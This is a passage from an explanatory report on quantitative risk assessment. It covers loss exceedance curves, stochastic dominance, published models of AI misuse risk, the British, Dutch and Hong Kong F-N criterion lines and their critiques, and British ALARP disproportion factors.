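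Over ten years without repairs, the randomly failing model has a 65% chance of at least one accident and almost no chance of ten. The possibly flawed model has a 90% chance of no accident and a 10% chance of ten accidents, costing $1 billion. One year of use, or a good enough test, would show whether it has the flaw, but no test could predict the years in which the other model will fail.

To keep the two apart, the assessor runs one simulation inside another. The outer simulation draws a set of inputs, such as a hijack frequency and a tail index, from the range the assessor considers plausible. The inner one simulates thousands of years with those inputs and produces one curve. The assessor repeats this for, say, a thousand sets of inputs. At each size of loss, the assessor marks the heights that 5%, 50% and 95% of the curves stay below, and joins the marks to form a band.

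Different inputs may produce the highest curves at different sizes of loss, so the upper edge of the band is usually not one of the thousand curves. The area under the edge may therefore differ from the 95th percentile of expected harm, and the assessor has to compute that percentile from the separate curves.

### When one curve is better than another

If one system's curve for the total is lower than or equal to another's at every size of loss, anyone who prefers less harm should prefer that system. This is first-order stochastic dominance. To see why it holds, let v(x) again be the badness of a loss of x. The average badness is

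E[v(L)] = v(0) + the area under v′(x) × P(L > x),

where v′(x) is the extra badness of one more unit of loss at x. For anyone who dislikes harm, v′(x) is never negative, so a lower curve cannot give a higher average. As noted earlier, the test can rank even some systems with an infinite mean loss.

When the curves cross, the assessor has to know more about v. For a risk-averse assessor, v′(x) never falls as x grows, so the right-hand part of the curve gets at least as much weight as the left. Second-order dominance uses only this fact. It compares the areas under the two curves to the right of each x. That area equals E[max(L − x, 0)], the expected loss beyond the first x units. If one system's area is no larger than the other's for every x, every risk-averse assessor will rank that system at least as high.

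The test is equivalent to comparing CVaR at every confidence level. In Rockafellar and Uryasev's minimisation formula, only the expected excess, E[max(L − t, 0)], depends on the system, so a system with a smaller expected excess at every t has a smaller CVaR at every α. The converse also holds, because the expected excess over t is the largest value of (1 − α)(CVaR − t) over all α.

The curves of A, B and C cross, so first-order dominance cannot rank them, but the areas to the right settle the order:

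| Deaths x | A: expected deaths beyond x | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.099 | 0.099999 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.0999 |

A's area is never larger than B's, and B's is never larger than C's, so every risk-averse assessor can accept the order A, B, C. This also explains why CVaR sometimes scored these systems equally but never reversed their order.

The result is fragile because A and B have equal expected harms. If A's yearly accident risk were 11% instead of 10%, its expected harm would be 0.11 deaths and it would no longer dominate B. A risk-neutral assessor would then prefer B, but the assessor whose badness score grows as deaths to the power 1.2 would still prefer A, which scores 0.11 against 0.25 for B. When two curves cross only once and both means are finite, the system with the lower curve at large losses dominates if its expected harm is no higher than the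 other's. If its expected harm is higher, the choice depends on how risk-averse the assessor is.

Heavy tails limit both tests. When both systems have infinite means, the area under each curve to the right of any loss is infinite, so second-order dominance cannot rank them. A system with the smaller tail index has the higher curve at large enough losses, so it cannot dominate the other, however rarely it fails. The result then depends on the part of the curve with the least evidence. If each system has a band of curves instead of a single curve, an assessor can at least compute both systems' curves from the same draws of the uncertain inputs and report how often one dominates.

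### AI risk models that stop at the average

Most published AI risk models do not produce a curve. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for monitoring AI systems, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period. Trout and colleagues' insurance formula multiplies severity, probability and usage, which also gives an expected loss.

*An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) gets closer to a curve in an example about a ranking algorithm trained on corrupted data. A thousand simulated runs produce a distribution of annual losses with a mean of $55,884. The paper restricts this distribution to the range between its 10th and 90th percentiles, then reports an "AI-VaR" of $81,589 at the 95% level. That figure is the 86th percentile of the full distribution, so annual losses exceed it in about one run in seven, compared with one in 20 for an ordinary 95% VaR. The restriction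 also removes the worst tenth of outcomes, which are the main reason to draw a curve.

Murray and colleagues published the most developed method, which has six steps, in December 2025. The analyst first chooses scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack, and then breaks each scenario into the quantities described earlier, such as the number of attackers and the damage per success. The third step is to estimate these quantities for a world without AI, and the fourth is to select benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that indicate what an AI model can do. In the fifth step, experts estimate how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. They give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range, then revise their answers after a discussion. The last step is to combine the estimates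 by simulation.

In each run, the simulation draws one value for every uncertain quantity and computes the expected harm. The spread between runs therefore reflects uncertainty about the inputs, "not run-to-run outcome variability". In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the method shows how uncertain the experts are about the area under the curve but does not produce the curve itself.

The paper's examples mix up actual and expected damage. Its abstract promises claims of the form "X % probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages", which an assessor would read off an exceedance curve. Its introduction gives the example of 90% confidence that *expected* annual damage exceeds $1 billion, which is the kind of claim the method can support. Suppose we know that an attack has exactly a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $10 billion. Expected annual damage is then certain to be $100 million,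 so the simulation would give no chance that it exceeds $1 billion, even though there is a 1% chance that actual damage does.

Murray and colleagues list the nested simulation as a possible extension, which they left out to keep the method simple. It would also need new data, because the experts gave ranges only for the mean damage of an attack, and plotting a curve requires knowing how much damage varies from one successful attack to the next.

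*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other eight, the researchers used estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five invented experts. In seven of the nine scenarios, expected annual losses were higher with the best AI available in October 2025 than without AI.

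For each scenario, the cyber paper plots uncertainty about the mean annual loss, not the distribution of annual losses. These plots become flatter as AI improves, which the paper describes as an increase in tail risk. The flattening shows that the estimators became less sure of the mean, but the chance of an extreme year could have risen by more than the flattening suggests, by less or not at all. The ranges for the eight scenarios without human experts may also be too narrow. In the ransomware scenario, where the researchers could compare the language model with human experts, the model's estimates were less uncertain, and its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower.

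The researchers advise against using their figures to make decisions. They acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a given amount to the expected harm.

### Scenario writers and underwriters

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) address the problem that nobody can estimate the frequency of a disaster nobody has imagined. They propose that one team write detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. The teams would publish the results and repeat the exercise with new scenarios. Keeping the groups separate should allow the underwriters to give a vivid but implausible story a very low probability.

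Their precedent is a 2024 request to insurers under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. The insurers had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the amount of explosive and the wind direction specified. This detail makes the loss easier to estimate but the probability almost meaningless, since that exact attack is practically impossible. The insurers had to estimate only the losses. To place the scenario on an exceedance curve, underwriters would also have to estimate how often any attack of roughly this kind happens in any city.

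Carpenter and colleagues aim to produce probability distributions, and their model could do so. It treats a year's loss as the sum of a random number of separate losses, as the simulation of the invoice agent does. But they derive expected harm, which is frequency times mean severity summed over scenarios, and a formula for the variance of the loss. These don't determine the exceedance curve, because many different curves share the same mean and variance.

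The proofs also use a moment-generating function, which in its usual form exists only if the probability of a large loss falls at least exponentially fast as the loss grows. No heavy-tailed distribution meets this condition. The formula for the mean holds without it, but the variance is infinite at most of the tail indices estimated for cyber losses and epidemics.

The model also assumes that catastrophes arrive independently, but Carpenter and colleagues expect real attacks to come in bursts, for instance after someone discovers a new weakness. If the average number of attacks stays the same, bursts leave expected harm unchanged but raise the chance of a very bad year, so the curve for the yearly total would be too low at its right-hand end.

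Still, the exercise would help an analyst who otherwise counts mainly disasters that have already happened. If imagined scenarios add $50 million a year to expected harm and the analyst would have counted only a fifth of that unprompted, the estimate without the exercise would be $40 million a year too low. The gain depends on how accurate the underwriters' figures are, and the underwriters would rarely find out.

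### Obstacles to drawing curves for AI

The workshop reported by Jackson and colleagues identified several reasons why AI risk models are hard to build, and most of them affect a curve more than an average. The first is that incident records seldom show which AI capability an attacker used, or whether the attack needed AI at all. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that expert judgement may have to make up for missing data on rare, severe harms, but that its limitations in this role are underexplored.

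Most models also treat their inputs as independent. A model with five inputs has ten pairs that could be correlated, and one with ten inputs has 45. Suppose an attack has two necessary steps, and the chance of success at each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, depending on how capable the AI is. If the two chances are independent, the attack succeeds 25% of the time on average. If they are always equal, because an AI that helps with one step also helps with the other, the average is 41%, and the chance that the true success rate is 81% doubles from a quarter to a half. Murray and colleagues capture part of this by taking all the inputs for each run from the same expert, so a run can reflect that expert's pessimism about several steps at once.

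Models also cover only some of the possible scenarios. Each missing scenario would add to the frequency of losses, so an incomplete curve is too low over at least some range. Workshop participants suggested that many current results are lower bounds, which can show that a system breaks a limit but not that it complies with one. Most models are also static, although attackers and defenders adapt to each other within days.

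Some proposals do not need a full curve. Jackson and colleagues describe an alternative to the six-step method that uses a network of linked probabilities to estimate whether an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a regulatory threshold. If that threshold is a size of loss, the output is one point on an exceedance curve. The ten-level risk matrix of Wisakanto and colleagues is coarser. According to Murray and colleagues, it sorts scenarios into broad bands of severity and likelihood. An assessor could turn the matrix into a rough curve by adding up the likelihoods from the most severe band down, provided the scenarios do not overlap. This would also show when many scenarios look acceptable individually but are too likely in total.

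Validation may be the hardest problem, because the modelled catastrophes have not happened. The left-hand end of a curve is easier to check. The operator of the invoice agent would know within a few years whether payment errors were as frequent and costly as forecast. But those records would be very little help in checking the forecast for hijacks, which have a different cause and account for almost all of the curve above $20 million.

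## F-N criterion lines: how they work and where they are inconsistent

An exceedance curve shows how often a system causes losses of a given size or larger, but someone still has to decide which curves are acceptable. Regulators of hazardous sites do this for deaths. They plot F(N), the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, against N to get an F-N curve, and draw a limit called the criterion line on the same graph. A system passes if its curve is on or below the line at every N.

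Both axes are usually logarithmic, so a limit of the form

F = K/Nᵇ

appears as a straight line with slope −b. K is the frequency the regulator allows for accidents with at least one death. The steepness b determines how much rarer the larger accidents have to be. If b is 1, accidents with ten times as many deaths have to be ten times rarer, and if b is 2, a hundred times rarer.

### From reactors to chemical plants

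F. R. Farmer, who worked on reactor safety at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, proposed a limit of this kind in 1967. Reactor designers had planned for a "maximum credible accident" and disregarded anything worse. Farmer plotted the frequency of possible accidents against the amount of radioactive iodine each would release, and drew a line that allowed large releases only if they were very rare. Later reactor studies, such as the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, plotted frequency against deaths instead.

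In Britain the idea reached the chemical industry through Canvey Island, a group of industrial installations on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and after some improvements ministers judged the risk just tolerable. An advisory committee then used Canvey as a benchmark for ports, roads and railways that carry dangerous substances. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes the committee's limit in its 1992 revision. The limit for a local community was one accident with 500 or more deaths in 5,000 years, and the committee drew a line of slope −1 through that point, which is F = 0.1/N.

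HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sets a stricter limit. An accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This limit also derives from Canvey, so the same "just tolerable" site has been used to support two limits that differ by a factor of ten. The difference matters for systems A, B and C from the first section, which all lie exactly on the older line. They cause 1, 100 and 100,000 deaths per accident and have the same expected harm of 0.1 deaths a year.

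The 2001 limit is a single point, so it does not fix a slope. It applies to one major industrial activity at a time, such as all the chemical units that a company controls in one place, and HSE warns that it may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. It is not law, but Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, report that British industry has accepted it for years, and that a site with its own criteria usually has to show that they are at least as strict. They also describe how HSE guidance from 2012 extended the point into a line with a slope of −1. The formula is F = 0.01/N, which gives 1 in 5,000 when N is 50. Risks below a parallel line a hundred times lower count as broadly acceptable. Between the two lines, the operator has to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

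Stanley and colleagues point out that companies sometimes misapply these limits by judging a single accident scenario against criteria meant for the total risk from a site. If ten scenarios could each kill 50 people and each was just within the limit, their combined risk would be almost ten times the limit.

HSE later estimated the risk around every British site that holds large amounts of dangerous substances. About 50 of the roughly 1,400 sites exceeded the 2001 point, according to O'Donnell (2009), in *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment for land use*. The estimates are cautious because HSE has to assume that each site holds the full quantity of every substance its permit allows. HSE responded by testing whether such estimates could guide decisions about new buildings near hazardous sites. Nine years later, Stanley and colleagues reported that there was still no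 agreement to use them routinely in this way.

### The Dutch and Hong Kong criteria

The Dutch line is much steeper. Rotterdam's policy rule on group risk, *Beleidsregel groepsrisicoverantwoording* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2026), gives three points for fixed installations: 1 in 100,000 a year for ten or more deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 or more, and 1 in a billion for 1,000 or more. These points lie on the line F = 0.001/N², which *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability* (Spouge and Skjong, 2015) lists for the Netherlands. The Dutch limit for transport routes is ten times higher and applies to each kilometre.

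Hong Kong uses two lines of slope −1, which Spouge and Skjong give as F = 0.001/N and F = 0.00001/N. Risks above the upper line are unacceptable, and those between the lines must be as low as reasonably practicable. Hong Kong Planning Department guidelines also include a vertical cut-off at 1,000 deaths that extends down to a frequency of 1 in a billion years.

| Highest allowed yearly frequency | 10 or more deaths | 100 or more | 1,000 or more |
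|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, slope −1 through the 2001 point | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hong Kong, upper line | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million, then 1 in a billion at the cut-off |
| Netherlands, fixed installations | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion |

The British and Dutch limits differ by a factor of 100 at ten deaths and 10,000 at a thousand. But the Dutch line, called an "orientation value", has always been a reference for officials to weigh rather than a legal maximum. If a building project in Rotterdam would exceed it, planners have to examine sites further away, lower-risk designs, measures at the source of the danger, and escape routes. They may then approve the project anyway. For the hazardous installation itself, the city requires a second calculation that includes additional safety measures. If the curve is still above the line,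 the city decides whether to accept it.

Dutch policy has also moved away from the curve. LPVL's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing by a national platform of safety specialists, reports that an evaluation found the curve a poor match for how officials and citizens think about danger. The Environment Act, in force since January 2024, instead relies on "attention areas", zones around a hazard where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* describes these areas as replacing group risk. Some authorities still use the orientation value in practice. Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Handreiking externe veiligheid artikel 7.18* (2024) requires a calculation where a project could plausibly exceed it, and Gemeente Rotterdam renewed its own rule in February 2026.

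The Hong Kong criteria have more legal force. The interim guidelines of 1990 applied only to new or expanding installations and to new building nearby. The present version, from 1993, also covers existing installations (Hung and Lee, 2020, *A Three-Decade Review of Risk Management Efforts in Hong Kong*). A government committee applies the guidelines administratively to sites with large stores of dangerous substances. For projects that need an environmental permit, they are part of a statutory process, and the Hong Kong Environmental Protection Department's *Technical Memorandum on Environmental Impact Assessment Process* makes meeting them the criterion for hazard to life.

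A court case tested how complete the curve has to be. The risk assessment for an aviation fuel depot mentioned that a tank could lose all its fuel at once, but the assessors left this out of the calculation because they thought it too unlikely. A nearby steel mill challenged the depot's permit and lost twice before Hong Kong's highest court quashed the permit in 2006. Hung and Lee report that assessors now have to include every accident more frequent than once in a billion years and check the combined frequency of the rarer ones.

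### How the slope changes the verdict

The slope of a criterion line determines how it treats systems with the same expected harm. Suppose a system can have only one size of accident, with N deaths, and has an expected harm of 0.1 deaths a year. Its accident frequency is then 0.1/N. Dividing this by the allowed frequency K/Nᵇ gives

0.1 × Nᵇ⁻¹ / K.

With a slope of −1, the number of deaths per accident cancels out, so a system's score depends only on its expected harm. With a slope of −2, the score rises in proportion to the deaths per accident. The next table shows the factor by which A, B and C exceed each limit. A number below 1 means the system passes.

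| Limit | A (1 death) | B (100 deaths) | C (100,000 deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| British point alone | 0 | 5 | 0.005 |
| Slope −1 through the British point | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Slope −2 through the British point | 0.2 | 20 | 20,000 |
| Hong Kong, with the cut-off | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Dutch line, extended to 100,000 deaths | 0 | 10,000 | 10 million |

Only B fails under the British point alone, as it did under the similar single-point limit in the first section. With a line of slope −1 through that point, all three systems fail by the same margin. With a slope of −2, A passes and C is far over the limit. (The Dutch line starts at ten deaths, so it does not apply to A.) Regulators who agree completely about accidents with 50 deaths can therefore reach different results for A.

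Choosing a slope of −2 over −1 gives a large accident more weight than the same number of deaths in separate accidents. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* finds no specific argument for a slope of exactly −2. It suggests that −1 could be enough up to about three to five deaths, and that the line could be steeper than −2 beyond 500 to 1,000, where an accident would overwhelm the emergency services. It also suggests that such refinements probably wouldn't change many decisions in Denmark, because ordinary plants mostly exceed their limits in the middle of the curve.

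Hong Kong's criterion line drops vertically at 1,000 deaths. Hung and Lee defend this cut-off as a way to keep hazardous installations away from crowded districts in a very dense city. However, the cut-off gives the 1,001st death far more weight than the thousandth. The sloping part of the line allows an accident that kills exactly 1,000 people once in a million years, but one that kills slightly more must be a thousand times rarer.

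### Heavy tails and steep lines

Suppose a system causes λ fatal accidents a year and their death tolls follow a power law with tail index a. Its F-N curve is F(N) = λ/Nᵃ, which is also a straight line on the graph. The ratio of the curve to the limit is

(λ/K) × Nᵇ⁻ᵃ.

If a is smaller than b, this ratio grows without limit as N increases. An uncapped power law with a tail index below the steepness of the line must therefore cross it somewhere, however rare the accidents are. If the curve starts below the line, it crosses at

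N = (K/λ)^(1/(b − a)).

A system with one fatal accident in 1,000 years has a tenth of the accident frequency that the British line of slope −1 allows at N = 1. With a tail index of 0.7, its F-N curve still crosses the line at about 2,150 deaths. Halving the accident frequency only moves the crossing to about 22,000 deaths.

If a is larger than b, the ratio is highest at one death, so whether the system passes depends only on how often it kills at least one person. Estimates for epidemics in an earlier section ranged from 0.4 to 1.7. Under a line of slope −1, an assessor who accepts the lowest estimate has to consider the largest possible accident, while one who accepts the highest needs only the total frequency of fatal accidents.

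A curve must cross a line of slope −1 if its tail index is below 1, which also makes its expected harm infinite. Expected harm is also infinite at a tail index of exactly 1, but the curve then runs parallel to the line, so the system passes if it has at most one fatal accident in 100 years. The Dutch slope is stricter because any curve with a tail index below 2 must cross it, and all such curves have infinite variance.

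If the number of deaths is capped, a heavy-tailed system can pass if its curve ends before it would cross the criterion line. With a cap of eight billion, the world's population, the British line allows one fatal accident in about 94,000 years for a tail index of 0.7 and one in 100 years for an index of 1.3.

The cap hardly matters under Hong Kong's cut-off, because the curve has to fall to 1 in a billion per year by 1,000 deaths. A system with a tail index of 0.7 could have at most one fatal accident about every eight million years. Showing with 95% confidence that an accident happens less than once in a billion years would take three billion site-years without one, by the zero-failure formula.

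### Evans and Verlander's objection

Whether a system passes depends on a single number, the largest ratio of its curve to the line. If C(N) is the highest frequency the line allows for N or more deaths, the number is

v = the maximum of F(N)/C(N) over all N,

and the system passes if v is at most 1. Gemeente Rotterdam uses the same number under the name "exceedance factor".

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, objected that such a rule can give unreasonable and inconsistent results. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, restate the argument in formulas. They call the rule a minimax because an assessor who uses it to choose between systems picks the one whose worst ratio is smallest, regardless of the rest of the curve.

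Four invented systems show what the maximum leaves out. The limit is the British line, F = 0.01/N.

| System | Accidents | Expected harm (deaths a year) | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 death, once in 100 years | 0.01 | 1 |
| Q | 100 deaths, once in 10,000 years | 0.01 | 1 |
| R | Both kinds, each half as often | 0.01 | 0.505 |
| S | All sizes up to a million deaths, with a curve that follows the line | 0.144 | 1 |

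P and Q both lie on the line. R has the same expected harm, but its two kinds of accident add to the curve at different values of N. At N = 1 its frequency is 0.005 + 0.00005, or 0.00505, about half of what the line allows, and at N = 100 it is exactly half. Under the rule, R therefore counts as about half as bad as P or Q, although a risk-neutral assessor would be indifferent between the three and a risk-averse one would place R between P and Q.

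S is the more troubling case. Expected harm is the area under a frequency curve, which for whole numbers of deaths is the sum of F(N) over all N. For S this is

0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000) = 0.144.

S passes even though its expected harm is more than 14 times that of P, Q or R. System A exceeds the same line by a factor of ten and fails, although its expected harm is only 0.1 and none of its accidents kills more than one person. Every risk-neutral or risk-averse assessor would prefer A to S.

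The same sum shows that any system with an expected harm of at most 0.01 deaths a year passes the British line, which has a slope of −1. Since F never rises with N, the first N terms of the sum are each at least F(N), so expected harm is at least N × F(N). If expected harm is at most 0.01, then F(N) is at most 0.01/N, which is the British limit. A system can also pass the line with a higher expected harm, as S does, up to 0.234 deaths a year if deaths are capped at eight billion. The British line is therefore no stricter about large accidents than a plain limit of 0.01 expected deaths a year. Only a steeper line, or a cut-off like Hong Kong's, can be stricter.

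The charge of inconsistency concerns systems that an assessor could judge either separately or together. Evans and Høj argue that if two systems are each just tolerable, the pair should be just tolerable too, provided the regulator adds the two limits together. In their example the limit for each system is 1/N. One system has an accident with 10 deaths once in ten years, and the other has an accident with 100 deaths once in 100 years. Each has a v of 1. The limit for the pair is 2/N, and the highest ratio, at ten deaths, is

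(0.1 + 0.01) × 10 / 2 = 0.55.

The pair therefore seems to be well within its limit, though neither system has changed. If both kinds of accident become 50% more frequent, each system has a v of 1.5 and fails separately, but the pair has a v of 0.825 and passes. The error always goes in this direction, because the pair's ratio at any N lies between the two separate ratios, so its maximum cannot exceed the higher of the two separate values of v. A limit on expected harm does not have this problem, because the pair's expected harm and its limit are both sums of the separate values. Evans and Verlander instead recommend expected disutility, the average badness of accidents, which also avoids the problem.

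Keeping the original limit of 1/N for the pair does not solve the problem. The pair then fails with a v of 1.1, only 10% above the limit, although its expected harm is twice that of either system.

The maximum also poorly reflects the benefit of safeguards. A safeguard that halves the frequency of R's 100-death accidents removes a quarter of R's expected harm but lowers v only from 0.505 to 0.5025. CVaR has a similar defect, since it ignores some reductions in the chance of an accident.

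### What counts as one system

A fixed line is harsher on large activities than on small ones. In Spouge and Skjong's example, a large passenger ship can have larger accidents than a small one, so using the same line for both would be too strict for the large ship and too lenient for the small one. Operators might respond by replacing one large ship with several small ones, which could raise total deaths. When the Dutch authorities tried their line for industrial sites on Schiphol airport, the airport's risk exceeded the limit by a wide margin. Spouge and Skjong conclude that the line did not suit an airport, rather than that the airport's risk was intolerable.

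One remedy is to scale the limit to the size of the activity. The committee that used Canvey as a benchmark for ports divided Canvey's risk by the tonnage of dangerous goods it handled, then multiplied the result by each other port's tonnage to set a "scrutiny" line for that port. A port above its line needed a closer look. Every British port came out below its line, though four needed a more detailed analysis to show it. Spouge and Skjong also mention an oil and gas company that scales its lines to the value of its assets. Scaling requires a measure of an activity's benefit, and tonnage is a much simpler measure for a port than any available for a general-purpose AI model.

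Regulators also have to decide whose deaths to count. Hong Kong's guidelines cover only people outside the installation. Rotterdam leaves out employees inside the applicant's attention area if they are also in a designated industrial risk area. An assessor who compares curves from different regulators has to check that N includes the same groups of people in each.

### Replies to the objection

Defenders usually argue that regulators do not treat the lines as automatic rules. HSE acknowledges drawbacks in the method but calls it "a helpful tool if used sensibly". Spouge and Skjong recommend using such lines only as guidelines that show where reducing risk might be worth the cost. If crossing a line only prompts a review, an error in v may cause unnecessary work or a missed review, but it does not by itself close a safe plant.

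This partly answers the objection. In Britain and Hong Kong, the risk from a system just under the upper line must still be reduced as far as is reasonably practicable, so S would still be scrutinised. But the priorities would still be wrong, because a regulator who examined the highest values of v first would start with A. The answer is also weaker where the line has legal force, as it does for environmental permits in Hong Kong.

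Supporters also value the method because it makes large accidents visible. An F-N curve shows whether frequent small accidents or rare large ones account for most of the expected deaths, which helps planners decide what to change. In a comparison of measures, O'Donnell lists "no significant disadvantages" for the curves and refers readers who doubt their validity to a 1998 paper by Hirst. HSE adds that the curves allow comparison with natural disasters. These are good reasons to draw the curve, but they don't justify basing the verdict on its highest ratio to a criterion line. A regulator could publish the curve and still set the limit on expected harm.

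A further advantage is that a regulator can set a criterion line without putting a price on life. Comparing the cost of a safeguard with the deaths it prevents requires such a price, and official values vary widely. For road transport, Spouge and Skjong found values from about $0.1 million per death prevented in one European country to $9.1 million in the United States. A limit on expected deaths has the same advantage, however, so this is an argument against relying only on cost-benefit analysis, not against Evans and Verlander. They may also be right about the drawback of using the lines. According to Spouge and Skjong, theoretical analyses show that F-N criteria tend to lead to more deaths than choosing safeguards by cost and benefit alone.

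### Keeping aversion out of the curve

An assessor who wants to give large accidents extra weight could make the line steeper or change the curve, for example by raising each death toll to the power 1.2 before plotting it. An accident with 100 deaths would then appear as 251 deaths, and C's accident with 100,000 deaths would appear as a million.

A review for HSE advised against building such weights into the estimate of risk. O'Donnell reports that it found some support for considering aversion to large accidents in the decision as a whole, but that most opinion was against including it in the numbers. Readers can check an unweighted curve, at least at its left-hand end, against records of how often accidents kill a given number of people. Weighting adds a judgement about how bad the accidents are, and a reader who disagrees with that judgement cannot easily separate it from the estimated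 frequencies.

Weighting can also count the same aversion twice. If the assessor raises deaths to the power 1.2 and the regulator then applies a line of slope −2, the effective slope is −2.4, which neither chose. At 100,000 deaths, this makes the limit a hundred times stricter.

Single scores that give large accidents extra weight have a related weakness, which O'Donnell calls "salami slicing". Suppose a developer plans homes for 100 people near a chemical plant, and one explosion would kill them all. With deaths raised to the power 1.2, the explosion counts as 251. If the developer splits the plan into two applications for 50 people each and the authority assesses them separately, the explosion counts as 109 in each, or 219 in total, though it would still kill all 100 people.

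## Disproportion factors: how much to spend on reducing risk

In Britain, the operator of a system below the upper criterion line must still make it safer as far as is reasonably practicable. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 imposes this duty on employers, for risks to the public as well as to their own workers. Engineers usually call it ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". ALARP applies to the next safeguard the operator could buy, whereas expected harm, CVaR and criterion lines grade the system as it stands.

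The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner killed when an underground roadway collapsed. As HSE summarises the case law, an employer can reject a practicable safeguard only if the money, time or trouble it requires would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

British regulators also sort risks into three zones:

- Intolerable: the operator must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost, or stop the activity.
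- Tolerable if ALARP: the operator may carry on, but must adopt every safeguard whose cost is not grossly disproportionate.
- Broadly acceptable: inspectors do not usually look for further improvements. For a member of the public, HSE puts the top of this zone at a one-in-a-million chance of death a year.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses the zones mainly to decide where its inspectors should spend their time. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* states that the legal duty to reduce risks as low as is reasonably practicable is the same in all three zones. An intolerable risk may already meet that standard, and an operator with a broadly acceptable risk may still have neglected a cheap safeguard.

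### The test and its numbers

A disproportion factor turns "grossly" into a number. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views, gives the formula. The operator may refuse a safeguard if

cost / benefit > disproportion factor.

The benefit of a safeguard is mainly the expected number of deaths it prevents, multiplied by a standard value for each. That value reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk, and HSE put it at about £1.65 million in 2008. The cost can include lost profit, but ONR does not consider whether the operator can afford the safeguard. Any money the safeguard saves the operator, for instance on repairs, is subtracted from the cost.

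John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested the best-known factors in the 1980s at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. HSE gave its own figures for major hazards in *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, and for chemical sites in *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which it has since withdrawn. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a review for the prime minister, describes how the nuclear industry applies the test in practice.

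| Source | Factor for low risks | Factor for high risks |
|---|---|---|
| Sizewell B inquiry, public | 2 | 10 |
| Sizewell B inquiry, workers | up to 3 | up to 3 |
| HSE, major hazards | at least 1, possibly 2 | at least 10 |
| HSE, chemical sites (withdrawn) | 1 | 10 |
| Nuclear practice, according to Fingleton | 1 | 10 |

All of these are rules of thumb. HSE has no formula for deciding when disproportion becomes gross, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to take into account. HSE's major-hazards policy treats a factor of 10 as the minimum at the edge of the intolerable zone, but its withdrawn guidance suggests 10 as a maximum. The withdrawn guidance also says it is "still unclear" how the factor should rise between the two ends. The rail regulator, ORR, gives no number. Its *Internal guidance on cost benefit analysis (CBA)* (2016) says operators should adopt a safeguard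 that costs less than its benefit, and use professional judgement if it costs more but not grossly more.

Most decisions don't involve a disproportion factor. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, HSE settles the great majority by checking whether the operator follows established good practice, and keeps cost-benefit analysis for complex, novel or very hazardous cases. Fingleton found that even nuclear operators mostly make qualitative arguments.

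Lawyers also disagree about whether disproportion has to be gross. Lord Mance, in a Supreme Court judgment that Fingleton cites, called that requirement "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording". Some lawyers consider his remark binding and others do not. Fingleton recommended replacing the test with plain proportionality. Minhinick reports in *Building our nuclear nation* that the government accepted the principle of all 47 of Fingleton's recommendations in March 2026, though it will meet some of them by other means. Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* says the government plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, which suggests that it will keep the phrase Fingleton wanted to drop.

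### A safeguard for system B

System B from the first section has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 100 people. Suppose a safeguard would halve that chance for ten years. It would prevent 0.5 expected deaths (0.0005 × 100 × 10). At an illustrative £2 million per death prevented, the benefit is £1 million.

If the safeguard costs £5 million, the ratio of cost to benefit is 5. The operator may refuse it at a factor of 3 but has to buy it at a factor of 10. The safeguard costs £10 million per death prevented, and the limit is £6 million at a factor of 3 and £20 million at a factor of 10.

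Discounting changes the ratio slightly. HSE recommends discounting future costs by 3.5% a year and future safety benefits by 1.5%. If the operator pays the £5 million at the start, benefits spread over ten years are worth about £920,000 today, and the ratio is 5.4.

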